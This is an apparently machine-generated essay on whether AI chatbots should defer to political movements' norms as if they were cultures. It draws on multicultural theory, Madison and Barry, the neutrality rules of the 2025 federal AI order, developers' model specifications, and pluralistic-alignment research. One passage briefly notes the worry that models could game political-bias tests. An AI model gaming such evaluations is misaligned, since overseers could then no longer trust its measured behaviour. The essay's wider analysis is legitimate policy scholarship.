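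A movement will find it hardest to show that its members did not choose their disadvantage. Kymlicka gives the strongest rights to indigenous peoples and national minorities, whom larger states absorbed by force. He gives immigrants a weaker claim because they chose to move. If emigrating weakens a claim, joining a movement at thirty should weaken it further. Defenders can answer that many people pick up their politics at home before they are old enough to choose it. That answer would help the miner's granddaughter more than it would help a recent convert.

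Writers on multiculturalism also distinguish burdens that come with a belief from burdens that arise when the believer's rules clash with the state's. A believer whose faith requires fasting has to put up with the hunger, which is a burden of the first kind. Simcha Goldman, a US Air Force officer and rabbi, faced the second kind when the Air Force stopped him from wearing a yarmulke. Liberal multiculturalists think others should help with burdens of the second kind. The distinction helps to sort complaints about chatbots. Hearing good evidence against a political doctrine is like the hunger, because it comes with holding the doctrine. Being refused help with a campaign letter, when opponents get that help easily, is more like the ban on the yarmulke.

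Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher sympathetic to group rights, explicitly excluded ideological movements from them. In *Social Movements and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Young proposed that oppressed groups have guaranteed representation in public decisions, including a veto over some policies that affect them directly. The proposal covers social groups, whose members share practices or a way of life, but not "ideological groups", whose members share political beliefs. Young's examples of ideological groups include Nazis, socialists, feminists and opponents of abortion. In Young's view, sharing a political belief does not make people a social group, even if they hold it passionately.

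Young allowed that an ideological group can sometimes become a social group. The mining town might be one, and so might some conservative towns. Such groups would still have to show that they were oppressed or disadvantaged, because Young thought privileged groups were already heard. American conservatives, whose candidate holds the presidency, would find that hard to show in national politics. They could make a better case about technology companies, where few employees share their views.

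### Peters on political orientation and algorithmic bias

In *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022), the philosopher Uwe Peters treats political orientation as part of a person's social identity and argues that AI systems can come to discriminate against people for it in the same ways as for their race or gender.

His main example is a program that learns from old CVs how to pick job applicants. If past recruiters marked conservatives down, the program may learn to do the same, using clues such as campaign work or the name of a college. The risk remains even if the recruiters were fair. A program trained only on Silicon Valley's hiring records will have few examples of conservatives or radical leftists in good jobs, and may treat their politics as a sign that they are unsuitable. Even accurate and complete records can lead to unfair decisions. If liberal students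 in some country get worse results because of an old disadvantage, a program that awards scholarships by predicted achievement may reject a liberal whose grades equal a conservative's.

Peters thinks political bias differs from other biases in how freely people express it. Most democracies have strong norms against racial and gender prejudice, but politicians and broadcasters insult their opponents openly and often win applause for it. Peters thinks this hostility also affects decisions where politics should not matter. In one experiment he cites, most people choosing between two scholarship applicants picked the one from their own party, even when the other had higher grades. Developers who label training data may show similar favouritism, and their colleagues are less likely to look for it because the prejudice seems normal. People cannot protect themselves by keeping quiet about their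 politics either, because software may be able to infer their views. Peters cites a facial-recognition program that told liberals from conservatives in 72 per cent of paired photographs, against 55 per cent for human judges.

Peters thinks legal protection for political orientation might help, but he warns that stronger norms of civility could silence people who have good reason to be angry, and that a healthy democracy needs some open hostility. He also accepts that racial and gender bias may do more harm and deserve attention sooner.

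Defenders of deference can cite Peters for the idea that politics is part of identity, but his conclusion does not help them. He confines his argument to decisions in which a person's politics should be irrelevant, and sets aside personalised feeds and deliberate filtering by platforms. The rejected job applicant wants the program to ignore politics, while someone who asks for deference wants the chatbot to adapt its answers to the user's politics. Taylor called the first kind of demand the politics of equal dignity and the second the politics of difference, and warned that they conflict. Here they conflict in practice, because a chatbot must know a user's politics to defer to them, and Peters fears software that can detect people's politics.

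Ulrik Franke raised a further concern the same year in a short commentary, *Algorithmic Political Bias—an Entrenchment Concern*. People often grow into the labels that others give them, so a program that keeps classifying someone as a conservative may make that person more firmly conservative. Franke thought this would be a loss because no party's programme contains every goal worth pursuing, and a country does better when voters can move between parties. In his reply, *Algorithmic Political Bias Can Reduce Political Polarization* (2022), Peters agreed that people often conform to labels but pointed out that they also rebel against them. If a program treats someone as a typical partisan, that person may change to prove it wrong, which would loosen political identities.

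The exchange did not settle which effect is larger. Peters's answer is plausible in hiring, because a rejected applicant has good reason to resent the label. A chatbot that deferred to its users' politics would label them in a pleasant way, many times a week, and they would have much less reason to rebel. Franke's concern therefore applies more strongly to deference than to the biased software that prompted it.

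### Partisans as communities in alignment research

Researchers who work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values, have also treated partisans as communities with outlooks of their own. An early example is *CommunityLM*, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) trained one copy of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on 4.7 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. They identified committed partisans by the accounts they followed, counting users as Republican, for instance, if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones.

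They then had each model complete sentences about 30 people and groups, such as Joe Biden, labor unions and big business, and used another program to score the completions as favourable or not. With the best wording, the two models matched an April 2020 national survey in 97 per cent of cases on which party liked the person or group more. The task was fairly easy, since answering "Democrats" every time would have scored 70 per cent and searching the tweets for surnames scored 93 per cent.

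Jiang and colleagues hoped that their models would help Republicans and Democrats leave their echo chambers and understand each other. They called the models an entry point, not a substitute for talking to the community. Used this way, the models represent each community's views to outsiders. A Democrat could consult the Republican model to learn what Republicans say without accepting any of it, and the paper does not suggest that a chatbot should answer Republicans the way that model does.

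Work on national cultures comes closer to deference, since it aims to make a model match a community's own judgments. Yao and colleagues recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to find out what those judgments were, and their results show how much work deference would take. Their estimate of a culture's values shifted when they left out some of its subgroups. Models that imitated members of a culture produced too narrow a range of views and favoured particular subgroups. People's answers to abstract questionnaires also poorly predicted what they prioritised in concrete situations. A developer who wanted to defer to conservatives would face the same problems, and could not solve them by reading a party platform or asking a senator.

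Three researchers at Google DeepMind looked at what might happen if assistants did match their users' values closely. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Some values in it belong to the whole society and others only to a subgroup. Each assistant keeps a picture, M, of its user's values, V, and updates it at every step:

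M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

The learning rate λ sets how quickly the assistant's picture of the user's values catches up with them. If λ is 0.1 and the values move steadily in one direction, the picture settles ten steps out of date. The assistant then pulls the user back towards these earlier opinions with a force α(M − V), where M is the picture, V is the user's current values, and α reflects how closely the assistant sticks to the picture and how persuasive it is.

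In the simulation, people use an assistant more when it agrees with them, whether or not either is right about the world. Tomašev and colleagues call the result a "trust trap", in which user and assistant stay aligned with each other while both lose touch with changing conditions. They conclude that assistants that adapt poorly could lock individuals and groups into outdated values. The simulated groups are abstract, so the results cannot show that real Republicans or Democrats would get stuck, and Tomašev and colleagues say they are not making a prescriptive ethical claim. But the trap is a risk that should concern a movement's members, even if its leaders might not mind it. A conservative in 2026 may want to change position on tariffs, and an assistant built to reflect the conservatism of 2024 would make that slightly harder.

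None of these researchers argue that a chatbot should defer to a party. Jiang and colleagues defend representation, and Tomašev and colleagues study a risk. Only Yao and colleagues set a target that resembles deference, and it applies to national cultures.

### A weak claim and a strong claim

A movement that compares itself to a culture could be making a weak claim or a strong one. The weak claim is that a chatbot should not demean or misdescribe the movement. The strong claim is that a chatbot should judge by the movement's norms when it serves the movement's members.

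Suppose a student asks a chatbot why many conservatives oppose a higher minimum wage. If it answers that they do not care about the poor, conservatives can fairly object. A better answer gives conservatives' own reasons, such as the fear that a higher wage will put the least skilled workers out of work, and then reports what economists have found, including any evidence against those reasons. A well-informed conservative should be able to recognise the account of the reasons, but the weak claim gives nobody grounds to object to the evidence.

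Loyal members can be a poor guide to what a movement thinks. Jiang and colleagues had their Republican model complete a sentence about Anthony Fauci, the government scientist who became the face of the American response to Covid-19. The most likely word was "liar", though with a probability of only 3 per cent, and "hero" came third. In the survey, Republicans' average rating of Fauci was just 8.4 points lower than Democrats' on a scale of 100. A chatbot that relied on Republicans' tweets and reported that "Republicans think Fauci is a liar" would have misdescribed most of them.

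Much of the weak claim follows from accuracy and equal treatment, which anyone can demand without special standing. Taylor's argument also accounts for a complaint that those two principles miss. A chatbot could sneer at conservatives and socialists equally, without saying anything false, by choosing unflattering facts and a weary tone. The miner's granddaughter would still have a complaint, even if she learned that the boy from the conservative family had received the same contempt.

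The strong claim looks most attractive when a norm governs the user's own conduct. Suppose a committed trade unionist asks a chatbot whether to cross a picket line at a supermarket, because the next supermarket is half an hour away. A good chatbot would see that crossing the line would be a small betrayal, not just a way to save petrol and time, and would help the user plan the longer trip. This is close to the advice about shiva, and most people would welcome it.

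It is less clear that the movement's standing explains why the advice is good. If the same user had said that picket lines were an outdated ritual, the right advice would change even though the union's norm would not, so the advice depends mainly on the user's own commitment. Defenders can reply that the community still matters, because workmates will judge the act by shared expectations whatever the person privately thinks. That is a good reason for the chatbot to know the norm and mention it, but it does not require the chatbot to adopt it.

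The strong claim is harder to defend when following a community's norms harms someone else. A libertarian landlord asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to evict a family who are a week late with the rent. Many libertarians hold that the lease settles the matter, so a chatbot that defers to their norms tells the landlord to go ahead. The tenant, a socialist, asks the same chatbot and is told that the eviction would be an outrage. The chatbot has treated each of them respectfully as a member of a political community, but it has given them opposite answers about the same act. Political norms often affect other people in a way that a mourning custom such as shiva does not, because a movement's programme is a plan for how everyone should live, including people who reject it.

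Critics can therefore accept nearly all of the case for recognition and still deny that it supports the strong claim. Taylor denies that anyone has a right to a favourable verdict. Kymlicka wants people to have secure access to their own culture, which does not oblige outsiders to reason as its members do. Peters wants employers and their software to disregard politics. Each gives a movement some reason to object to contempt, but the landlord's case requires much more than that.

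One of defenders' two replies is that a chatbot is a servant rather than a judge, and should follow the household's customs as a kosher caterer does. But the caterer's customers get kosher food because they order it, and a libertarian can likewise ask for or buy a libertarian adviser. Any customer can do that, so the argument gives movements no special standing.

The other reply draws on Taylor's remark about liberalism. A chatbot that advises the landlord to wait a month is also applying somebody's norms, probably its developer's, so rejecting the strong claim leaves the chatbot following the developer's tradition. This is true, and it is a good reason for developers to state their models' standards openly and defend them to people who disagree. But it does not show that the landlord and the tenant should each hear the answer their own side prefers. If libertarians think the developer's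 standard is too hard on landlords, they can argue that it is mistaken, and the tenant can respond.

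## The view that these are factional interests to be settled by politics

Perhaps opposing movements, such as those of landlords and tenants, are owed only the freedom to argue that a chatbot's standard is mistaken. On this view, a demand for congenial AI is like a demand for a lower tax or a new railway line. Its supporters may be numerous, sincere and even right, but who they are doesn't strengthen their case, and they should make it in public, where their opponents can answer. Federalist No. 10, the classic American statement of how a country can live with such demands, predates the country's political parties.

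### Madison on faction

In November 1787, James Madison argued to New Yorkers in *The Federalist No. 10* that the proposed Constitution would control "the mischiefs of faction". A faction could be a majority or a minority. He thought unequal property was the most common cause of faction, but he also listed zeal for different opinions about religion and government, which describes an ideological movement well.

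Madison thought faction could be cured by removing its causes or by controlling its effects. A government could remove the causes by abolishing liberty, which he thought worse than faction itself, or by giving every citizen the same opinions and interests, which he thought impossible. He therefore turned to controlling the effects. A majority faction is more dangerous than a minority one, which will usually lose the vote. Madison's remedy was a large republic, which contains so many groups with different aims that no single one can easily gather a majority to oppress the rest. The groups check one another even if none is especially virtuous.

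GSA's contract clause is a small example. In April 2026 CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy and EPIC (2026), four groups concerned with civil liberties and democracy, objected to the neutrality principle and to a licence that would have let the government use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose". Software companies also objected to the neutrality principle, but for commercial reasons. By August, EPIC reported, GSA had removed the provision requiring systems to produce outputs for all lawful purposes but kept the "unbiased AI principles". According to Will's report on the final text of 28 September, GSA had also removed the ban on partisan judgments. Outsiders cannot tell which objection led GSA to make these changes, but neither the administration nor its critics got everything they wanted.

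Madison also warned that people should not judge their own causes, because their interests will bias them, and that groups are even less fit to do so. A conservative organisation that decides which answers about conservatism are fair is judging its own cause, and so is a company that decides this when nearly all its employees vote the same way.

Madison thought nobody could give every citizen the same opinions. Chatbots may weaken that assumption, because if most people come to rely on a few models for information, whoever controls the models' slant could make public opinion a little more uniform. Someone who shares Madison's fears therefore has a reason to oppose slanting a chatbot that serves the whole public toward any movement, even one that most voters support.

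### Barry on the appeal to culture

A movement should expect opposition, as Madison explains, and the British political philosopher Brian Barry explains why it cannot avoid that opposition by calling itself a culture. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), Barry attacked the kind of multiculturalism that Taylor and Kymlicka had defended, and devoted a chapter to the misuse of the word "culture". The summary of the Romanian edition, *Abuzul culturii* (Barry, Caraiani and Popa), says that "it is part of my culture" is an anthropological description, not a moral justification. Barry's examples include whaling, ritual practices and political traditions.

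Suppose a village has never allowed women on its council. A villager who tells a visitor that this is the local tradition has explained the practice but has not shown that it is fair. Similarly, someone who says "conservatives believe that marriage joins a man and a woman" has reported a belief. A chatbot should report it accurately too, but the fact that conservatives believe it is no reason for anyone else to agree.

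Barry was also suspicious of exemptions. He argued that if a law is important enough to impose on people, there is usually no good case for excusing one group, and if the state can safely excuse one group, perhaps nobody needs the law. He accepted some exceptions on practical grounds. The argument works well for chatbots, where changing a rule for everyone is often as easy as changing it for some. Suppose conservatives complained about an OpenAI rule against strengthening political endorsements. OpenAI should apply the rule to everyone, including Newsom's supporters, if it is sensible, and drop it for everyone if it is not. OpenAI could make that decision without settling whether conservatism is a culture.

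Multiculturalists can reply that Barry has answered a claim they do not make, namely that a custom is just because it is customary. Kymlicka argues that people need a secure culture in order to run their own lives, and Barry's distinction between describing and justifying does not refute that argument. But the distinction does count against a chatbot that judges an eviction by libertarian norms merely because the landlord is a libertarian.

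Another problem is that almost nobody would defer to every norm. *Reaching for my gun*, a paper sceptical of the word "culture" in political theory, points out that a liberal cannot endorse rights for racists or sadists simply because they appeal to their culture. Someone therefore has to check what a norm permits before deferring to it. A developer could check only for cruelty and defer to all other norms. Many people treat religious customs in roughly this way, and it works tolerably well when a custom mainly affects those who follow it.

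### Why a political programme invites rebuttal

An environmentalist who says that the country should close its coal plants is making a claim about the country, not about environmentalists. Suppose a chatbot defers to each group, telling environmentalists that the plants should close and coal miners that the plants should stay open. The environmentalist gets a congenial answer, but the chatbot has treated the claim as just something that environmentalists happen to think. A movement that was content with this would have stopped trying to persuade anyone.

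Deference would also leave the movement's mistakes uncorrected. According to Cooley's (2004) review of *Culture and Equality*, Barry held that liberal democracy depends on a general belief in truth, "as against my truth or your truth". If closing the coal plants too quickly would cause blackouts in hospitals, environmentalists and the voters they hope to win over need to know that. A chatbot that withheld the evidence out of respect would do both groups a disservice.

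The contrast with culture is imperfect, because many religions also claim to be true for everyone. A Catholic may fast during Lent and also want the law to forbid abortion. Most people respect the fast without debating it, but they argue about the law. The important distinction is therefore between demands about the believer's own conduct and demands about everyone's, and most of a political movement's demands are of the second kind.

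### Critics who see one side's agenda in the 2025 order

Many critics of Trump's order think it tries to win a political argument by calling one side's position neutral. On the day he signed it, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard". In a statement carried by Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025), it predicted that the administration would use the standard for "its own ideological ends". In a letter to GSA the following April, CDT and its partners argued that a vendor could not supply an unbiased model while also disfavouring the viewpoints the government had listed. That goes slightly too far, since a model could present DEI as one contested position among many and favour none of them. But a vendor that wanted to keep its contract would have good reason to treat DEI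 less favourably than the other positions.

Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) called the policy "coerced ideological compliance" and focused on how officials might use a vague term. In its most useful example, Missouri Attorney General Andrew Bailey wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump last among the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey accused the companies of disregarding "objective historical facts". But such a ranking is a judgment about which facts matter most, and people who agree on the facts could still disagree about it. If a federal contracting officer took Bailey's approach, a vendor could lose a contract over an unflattering opinion of the president.

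Brookings also compared the order to China's requirement that AI follow Communist Party ideology, but this comparison is much less persuasive. As WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government encourages tech giants* explains, Chinese regulators approve models before release and make companies filter out banned subjects such as the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Trump's order requires no such filters and relies on companies to disclose how their models work.

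The best evidence for the critics comes from people who worked on the order. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that among the biases it targeted, "really DEI is the main one". An activist whom Sacks had asked to help define "woke AI" described the work in City Journal the same week. The activist argued that every AI company has to build its models on some set of values, so the only question is which set, but also praised Trump for supporting models that are "factual, neutral, and aligned with America's national interests". These claims are hard to reconcile, because if every model rests on somebody's values, the order can only favour some values over others. The national interest is not a neutral standard either, since American elections are partly disputes over what it is.

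The activist, who helped to shape the order, also expected federal contracts to "profoundly influence" the whole industry, because the government is often the largest customer of big technology firms. The activist hoped for this broader effect, although Trump presented the order as a restrained decision about the government's own purchases.

The critics also have a stake in the dispute. The Leadership Conference (2025), a civil rights coalition, responded to the order by saying that "there is no such thing as woke AI", only AI that discriminates and AI that works. The coalition was taking a side, and the Gemini pictures count against its claim. Okolo, an AI researcher at Brookings, told Michigan Public (2025) that some people regard basic scientific facts as left-leaning, which is true but does not explain the Trump poem. In its study of seven chatbots, Brookings rejected calls to build in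 conservative values "guised as neutrality", but found merit in both the conservative complaint and liberals' fears about pressure from the White House.

People who share Trump's aim also have doubts, but about enforcement rather than motive. *Trump's Woke AI Efforts Should Focus on the Real Problem*, from the free-market think tank R Street, calls neutrality a worthy aspiration that does not translate into enforceable policy. RealClearMarkets' *Let's Prevent 'Woke AI' Through Evidence, Not Edict* (2025) supports accurate and objective models but favors open testing over a definition from Washington.

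The evidence that the order had partisan motives is stronger than the evidence that its rule is partisan, since the wording applies to every side. People who hold the factional view need not be shocked by the motives, because it is normal for a party that wins an election to buy the software it prefers. They object when the party describes its preference as neutrality, because this makes its opponents look biased merely for disagreeing.

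### Parties are not always factions

This view is weaker for relying on the word "faction", which is an insult. Teaching American History's *Federalist 10* notes that Madison used "party" as a synonym for "faction" throughout the essay. On that usage, anyone who organises to change what chatbots say about politics is suspect, whatever their reasons.

Several political theorists have since distinguished parties from factions. The American theorist Nancy Rosenblum, who defended parties in *On the Side of the Angels* (2008), distinguished the two by their aims. Partisans offer the whole country an account of the common good, whereas a faction pursues its own advantage. In *The partisan claim* (2016), Jonathan White and Lea Ypi of the London School of Economics set a stricter standard. They argue that partisans claim to advance principles that do not reduce to the beliefs or interests of a particular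 group, accept that others may contest the claim, and try to persuade them with reasons that anyone could share. In *Response*, a later reply to critics, White describes the standard as "general and reciprocal justifiability". Roughly, the reasons must apply to everyone, and partisans must be willing to accept the same reasons from their opponents.

Erica Knight's complaint about the Vance post can easily meet this standard. If a chatbot helps one party's publicists, it should help the other's, and a Democrat could make the same argument next year. A demand that chatbots praise Trump because his supporters are loyal customers would fail the standard, since it gives a Democrat no reason to agree. Both demands are political and would benefit conservatives, but only the second is factional in the bad sense.

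White and Ypi say that the same group can show features of both party and faction, depending on its choices and circumstances. *Political parties*, a later text on the same theme, acknowledges that real parties often look like factions and that large campaign donations sometimes undermine their public role. The complaint about woke AI also has features of both. Conservatives who publish paired tests and invite others to repeat them are giving reasons for it, but officials who object only when a chatbot is rude about their own leader are harder to defend.

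Opponents can hold people to a principle they state publicly, even if it disguises an interest, as a sceptic might say of the appeal to objectivity in Bailey's letter. If Bailey believes that companies should answer for chatbots that distort a president's record, Democrats can ask why he has not written about a chatbot that distorts Biden's. He must then apply the principle to both presidents or admit that it was never his reason. A claim to deference is much harder to test this way, because someone who says "this is what our community believes" makes no commitment about anyone else.

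This correction changes the third view's tone more than its conclusion. Movements that demand better treatment from AI may be public-spirited, and developers should not dismiss them as lobbyists. But these movements still have no special standing, because the value White and Ypi see in partisanship comes from the reasons partisans offer, and others must be free to reject those reasons.

### What ordinary politics would ask of a developer

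The first duty of a company such as OpenAI would be to hear the argument. When a conservative reports that the chatbot refused to help with a post about Vance, the company should try the same request about politicians from several parties and correct any difference it finds. It should do the same for a complaint from a tiny libertarian group. Numbers decide elections, but the number of people who complain about an answer doesn't determine whether it is accurate.

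The company should also publish its reasons so that people can challenge them. Anthropic has published a "constitution", a document setting out the values it wants Claude to have. The activist in City Journal objected that it drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and on ideas the activist traced to critical race theory. This is how the process should work, because the activist could name a passage and Anthropic could defend or revise it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also developed tests to measure political bias, but Brookings found that the companies disclosed too little for outsiders to know how they had built the tests or whether a model could game them. Brookings recommended a shared standard that independent evaluators could apply.

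Elon Musk took the opposite approach in July 2025. A user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, according to Brookings, a new version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning that people have too few children to keep the population stable. Musk may have had good reasons for preferring that answer, but he gave Grok's users none they could examine, and people who disagreed could only complain to Musk, who had made the change.

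Accepting lawful decisions means that a developer can oppose a rule in public comments, in court and at the next election, but should not pretend to comply while evading the rule. It can also decline to sell to the government. The neutrality terms cover only what agencies buy, and Vought exempted AI that a contractor uses for its own administrative work. A developer could therefore meet the terms in the model it sells to the Department of Energy and sell a different model to everyone else. Whether the government may also use its power to change what the public hears is a separate question.

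Finally, the developer would not grant a demand merely because of who made it. It could test a change by trying to explain it without naming the people who asked for it. "The model now helps with campaign posts for any lawful candidate" would pass this test, but "The model is now gentler about conservative ideas because conservatives were upset" would not. The company might reach a similar result, though, by finding that the old answers were unfair and correcting them for every movement. Users could still ask for a conservative speech or a socialist reading list.

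### Companies that nobody elected

Conservatives can reasonably object to being told to argue and vote, because nobody votes on what ChatGPT says. A few companies choose the values, train the models and release them to hundreds of millions of people, and a movement whose members rarely work at those companies has little influence over those values. When Vance asked the public to hold developers to account, he was asking for the politics this view recommends.

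One reply is that private companies are entitled to make mistakes. A contributor to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* found that OpenAI's moderation system was likely to block television violence, even in animated superhero programmes suitable for children. The contributor thought such decisions could be flawed but were "not for the government to make". This argument supports limiting officials' power, but it does little to address the concerns of users who think the companies have too much power.

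Competition is a more promising answer, and closer to Madison's. Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Warning on Chatbots Echoes Trump Attacks on Woke AI* argues that regulators should make sure the market contains a variety of models instead of policing each one's politics, and questions holding chatbots to a stricter standard of neutrality than the partisan newspapers and talk shows that Europeans already consume. But starting a good chatbot is harder than starting a newspaper, as two conservative companies have found. When Brookings tested Gab's Arya, it gave conservative answers to almost every question but varied its answer on 42.5 per cent of them when asked again, and sometimes jumbled the letters. Truth Social's Truth Search cited conservative outlets and still scored on the left. Both have probably improved since, or could. Madison was counting on many rivals, but for now a conservative who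 wants the most capable model has only a few companies to choose from.

Legislators can address that by requiring companies to disclose their models' standing instructions, paying for independent tests or making it easier for new companies to compete. They could also define acceptable answers themselves, but the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman told NOTUS (*Tech Companies Are Rejecting Trump’s Proposed ‘Woke’ AI Ban*) that truth may then be "determined by whoever is in power in that moment". Hickok (2026) pointed out that Vought's memo lets vendors evaluate their own models, so companies still do much of the judging even where the government has written the rule.

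The objection is therefore right that developers hold power without enough accountability, but conservatives share this grievance with socialists, Catholics and people who have no politics. If the public deserves more say over chatbots, each of them deserves a share of it. A company that deferred to the conservative movement would give some of its power to another group that the rest of the public had not chosen, and the socialist tenant would have no more say than before.

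## The view that one rule should bind every side

A company that chose a procedure in advance and applied it to everyone could avoid favouring whichever movement complains most effectively. OpenAI, for example, would not have to decide whether conservatism resembles a culture or whether environmentalists are a faction. When someone objected to an answer, it would only have to check whether the chatbot had followed the procedure.

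The American philosopher John Rawls argued that people will choose fair principles for their society if they choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy in it, because they cannot then tailor the principles to suit themselves. A libertarian and a socialist could try something similar by agreeing on a rule for how an AI answers political questions before either knows which of them will own the company that makes it.

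Many rules treat everyone alike. A chatbot could refuse every political question, give every user both sides' arguments, or tell every user what that user's own party believes. Supporters of this view therefore need a reason for choosing one rule over the others.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a major revision on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed guidance on style but kept a stronger default that models approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not infer such a request from a guess about what they would like to hear. In an example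 from the Spec described in Clubic's French report, *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who have told ChatGPT they are committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision unless they explicitly ask for a partisan view.

OpenAI is more flexible about culture. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the style of an answer should adapt to the user's language, culture and tastes, which the model can learn from context. The revision also added a default of following relevant social norms. So a model can pick up cultural habits without being told to, but needs an explicit request before it adopts a political perspective. The difference seems to depend more on what the model is adapting than on who is asking. A conservative who likes blunt answers can get them without asking, but a Catholic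 who asks whether the law should forbid abortion should presumably get an answer as objective as anyone else's.

Some cases fall between personal priorities and political perspectives. OpenAI lets a model comparing job offers use priorities the user has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it states the assumption. A trade unionist's refusal to cross picket lines could count as either a priority or a political perspective. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases, and the example of the Democrats fits that description.

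An earlier version of the Spec did distinguish between kinds of group. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) barred hateful content about "protected groups" and gave race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability as examples. The list ended with "etc." but did not mention political belief. No user or developer could lift the ban. In two examples, the model refuses to write "no white people" in an advertisement for a roommate but agrees to write "no parents". The Spec did not make clear whether the model should agree to exclude Republicans.

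In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people on every side of deep disagreements. Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded words, and by default not volunteer opinions on subjects such as abortion. This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people will dislike it. Anthropic also wants people of many traditions, religions and worldviews to have reason to welcome Claude. A political movement could plausibly call itself a worldview, so the constitution separates political from cultural groups even less than the Spec does, though it doesn't entitle either kind of group to the factual answers it would prefer.

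Writing a rule down does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, found that GPT-4.1 followed the rules 79 per cent of the time on average. It did worse on avoiding political manipulation, while OpenAI's models were relatively good at presenting varied political opinions. Those models are now old, but OpenAI said in October 2026 that its current ones still do not fully follow the Spec.

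### Why complete neutrality is impossible, and eight substitutes

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no rule could make a model completely neutral. A developer who asks for tolerance and civility has already chosen some values over others. Taking a middle position is not neutral either, because moderates also have a political position, and staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that a developer had succeeded, since the effects of an answer are uncertain and outsiders cannot know the developer's intentions. Training also introduces biases, and a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular answer.

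Fisher and colleagues still think some neutrality is worth pursuing. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer, three to a system's behavior across many conversations, and the last to the whole market of models.

| Approximation | What it means in practice | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
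| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Users may miss facts they need, such as what their rights are |
| Avoidance | The model offers a related fact but no direct answer | The user may be frustrated, or take the fact as an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents every reasonable viewpoint | Answers grow long, and weak views can look as sound as strong ones |
| Output transparency | The model takes a side and labels the answer as biased | The answer can still sway the reader |
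| Uniform neutrality | The system answers alike whoever asks, and treats similar topics alike | Advice becomes generic |
| Reflective neutrality | The system mirrors each user's politics | Users see less of opposing views |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's leanings | Users who know of a bias can still be influenced by it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many systems with different biases compete | Users may get contradictory answers, and unsafe systems may spread |

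Uniform and reflective neutrality are almost opposites. Fisher and colleagues write uniform neutrality as M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L), meaning that the model M gives roughly the same answer to question x whether the information about the user is K or L. Under reflective neutrality, each kind of user gets a matching model, so the libertarian landlord and the socialist tenant would get opposite answers about the eviction. A company that applied reflective neutrality to every movement would be deferring to all of them, so equal application does not rule out cultural deference. Uniform neutrality does rule it out, because an answer cannot follow a community's norms if it ignores which community the user belongs to.

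### Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), by Fisher's co-author Taylor Sorensen and other colleagues, had already distinguished three forms of pluralism. Each form calls for a different kind of answer to the question of whether abortion should be legal.

A model with Overton pluralism gives one answer that covers the whole range of reasonable positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as acceptable in public debate. A model with steerable pluralism argues from a particular position when someone directs it to, such as a user asking for the Catholic case or the feminist one. A model with distributional pluralism gives answers that match the spread of opinion in some population. If 60 per cent of that population wanted abortion to be legal, about 60 of every 100 answers would say it should be.

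Distributional pluralism, which underlies Yao and colleagues' definition of cultural alignment, suits researchers who want to simulate a survey. It works poorly for a chatbot, because each user would see one opinion, drawn more or less at random, and most would see the majority opinion.

Steerable pluralism fits OpenAI's rule that users may ask for a perspective. The essay *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* argues that companies should let people make an informed choice about a model's political bias instead of quietly personalising the model's advice. Such a choice would give movements much of what they want, as long as their members asked for it. But somebody still has to decide what the model does for users who express no preference.

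Overton pluralism gives those users a default but little guidance on what to leave out. One measure of it, the OvertonScore, is the share of acceptable perspectives that an answer includes, so a developer can always raise the score by adding a missing one, though readers may not find the answer better.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose asking the readers. They define the neutral answer to a controversial question as the one that opposing sides approve of equally and as highly as possible. Let s₁(x, y) be the average approval that people on one side give to answer y to question x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let s₂(x, y) be the other side's average. The best answer, y*, is then

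y* = argmin |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|, for y in P(x)

The expression "argmin" means "the answer for which this quantity is smallest". P(x) is the Pareto frontier, the set of answers that cannot be made more popular with one side without becoming less popular with the other. The rule first discards every answer off the frontier, then picks the remaining answer with the smallest gap.

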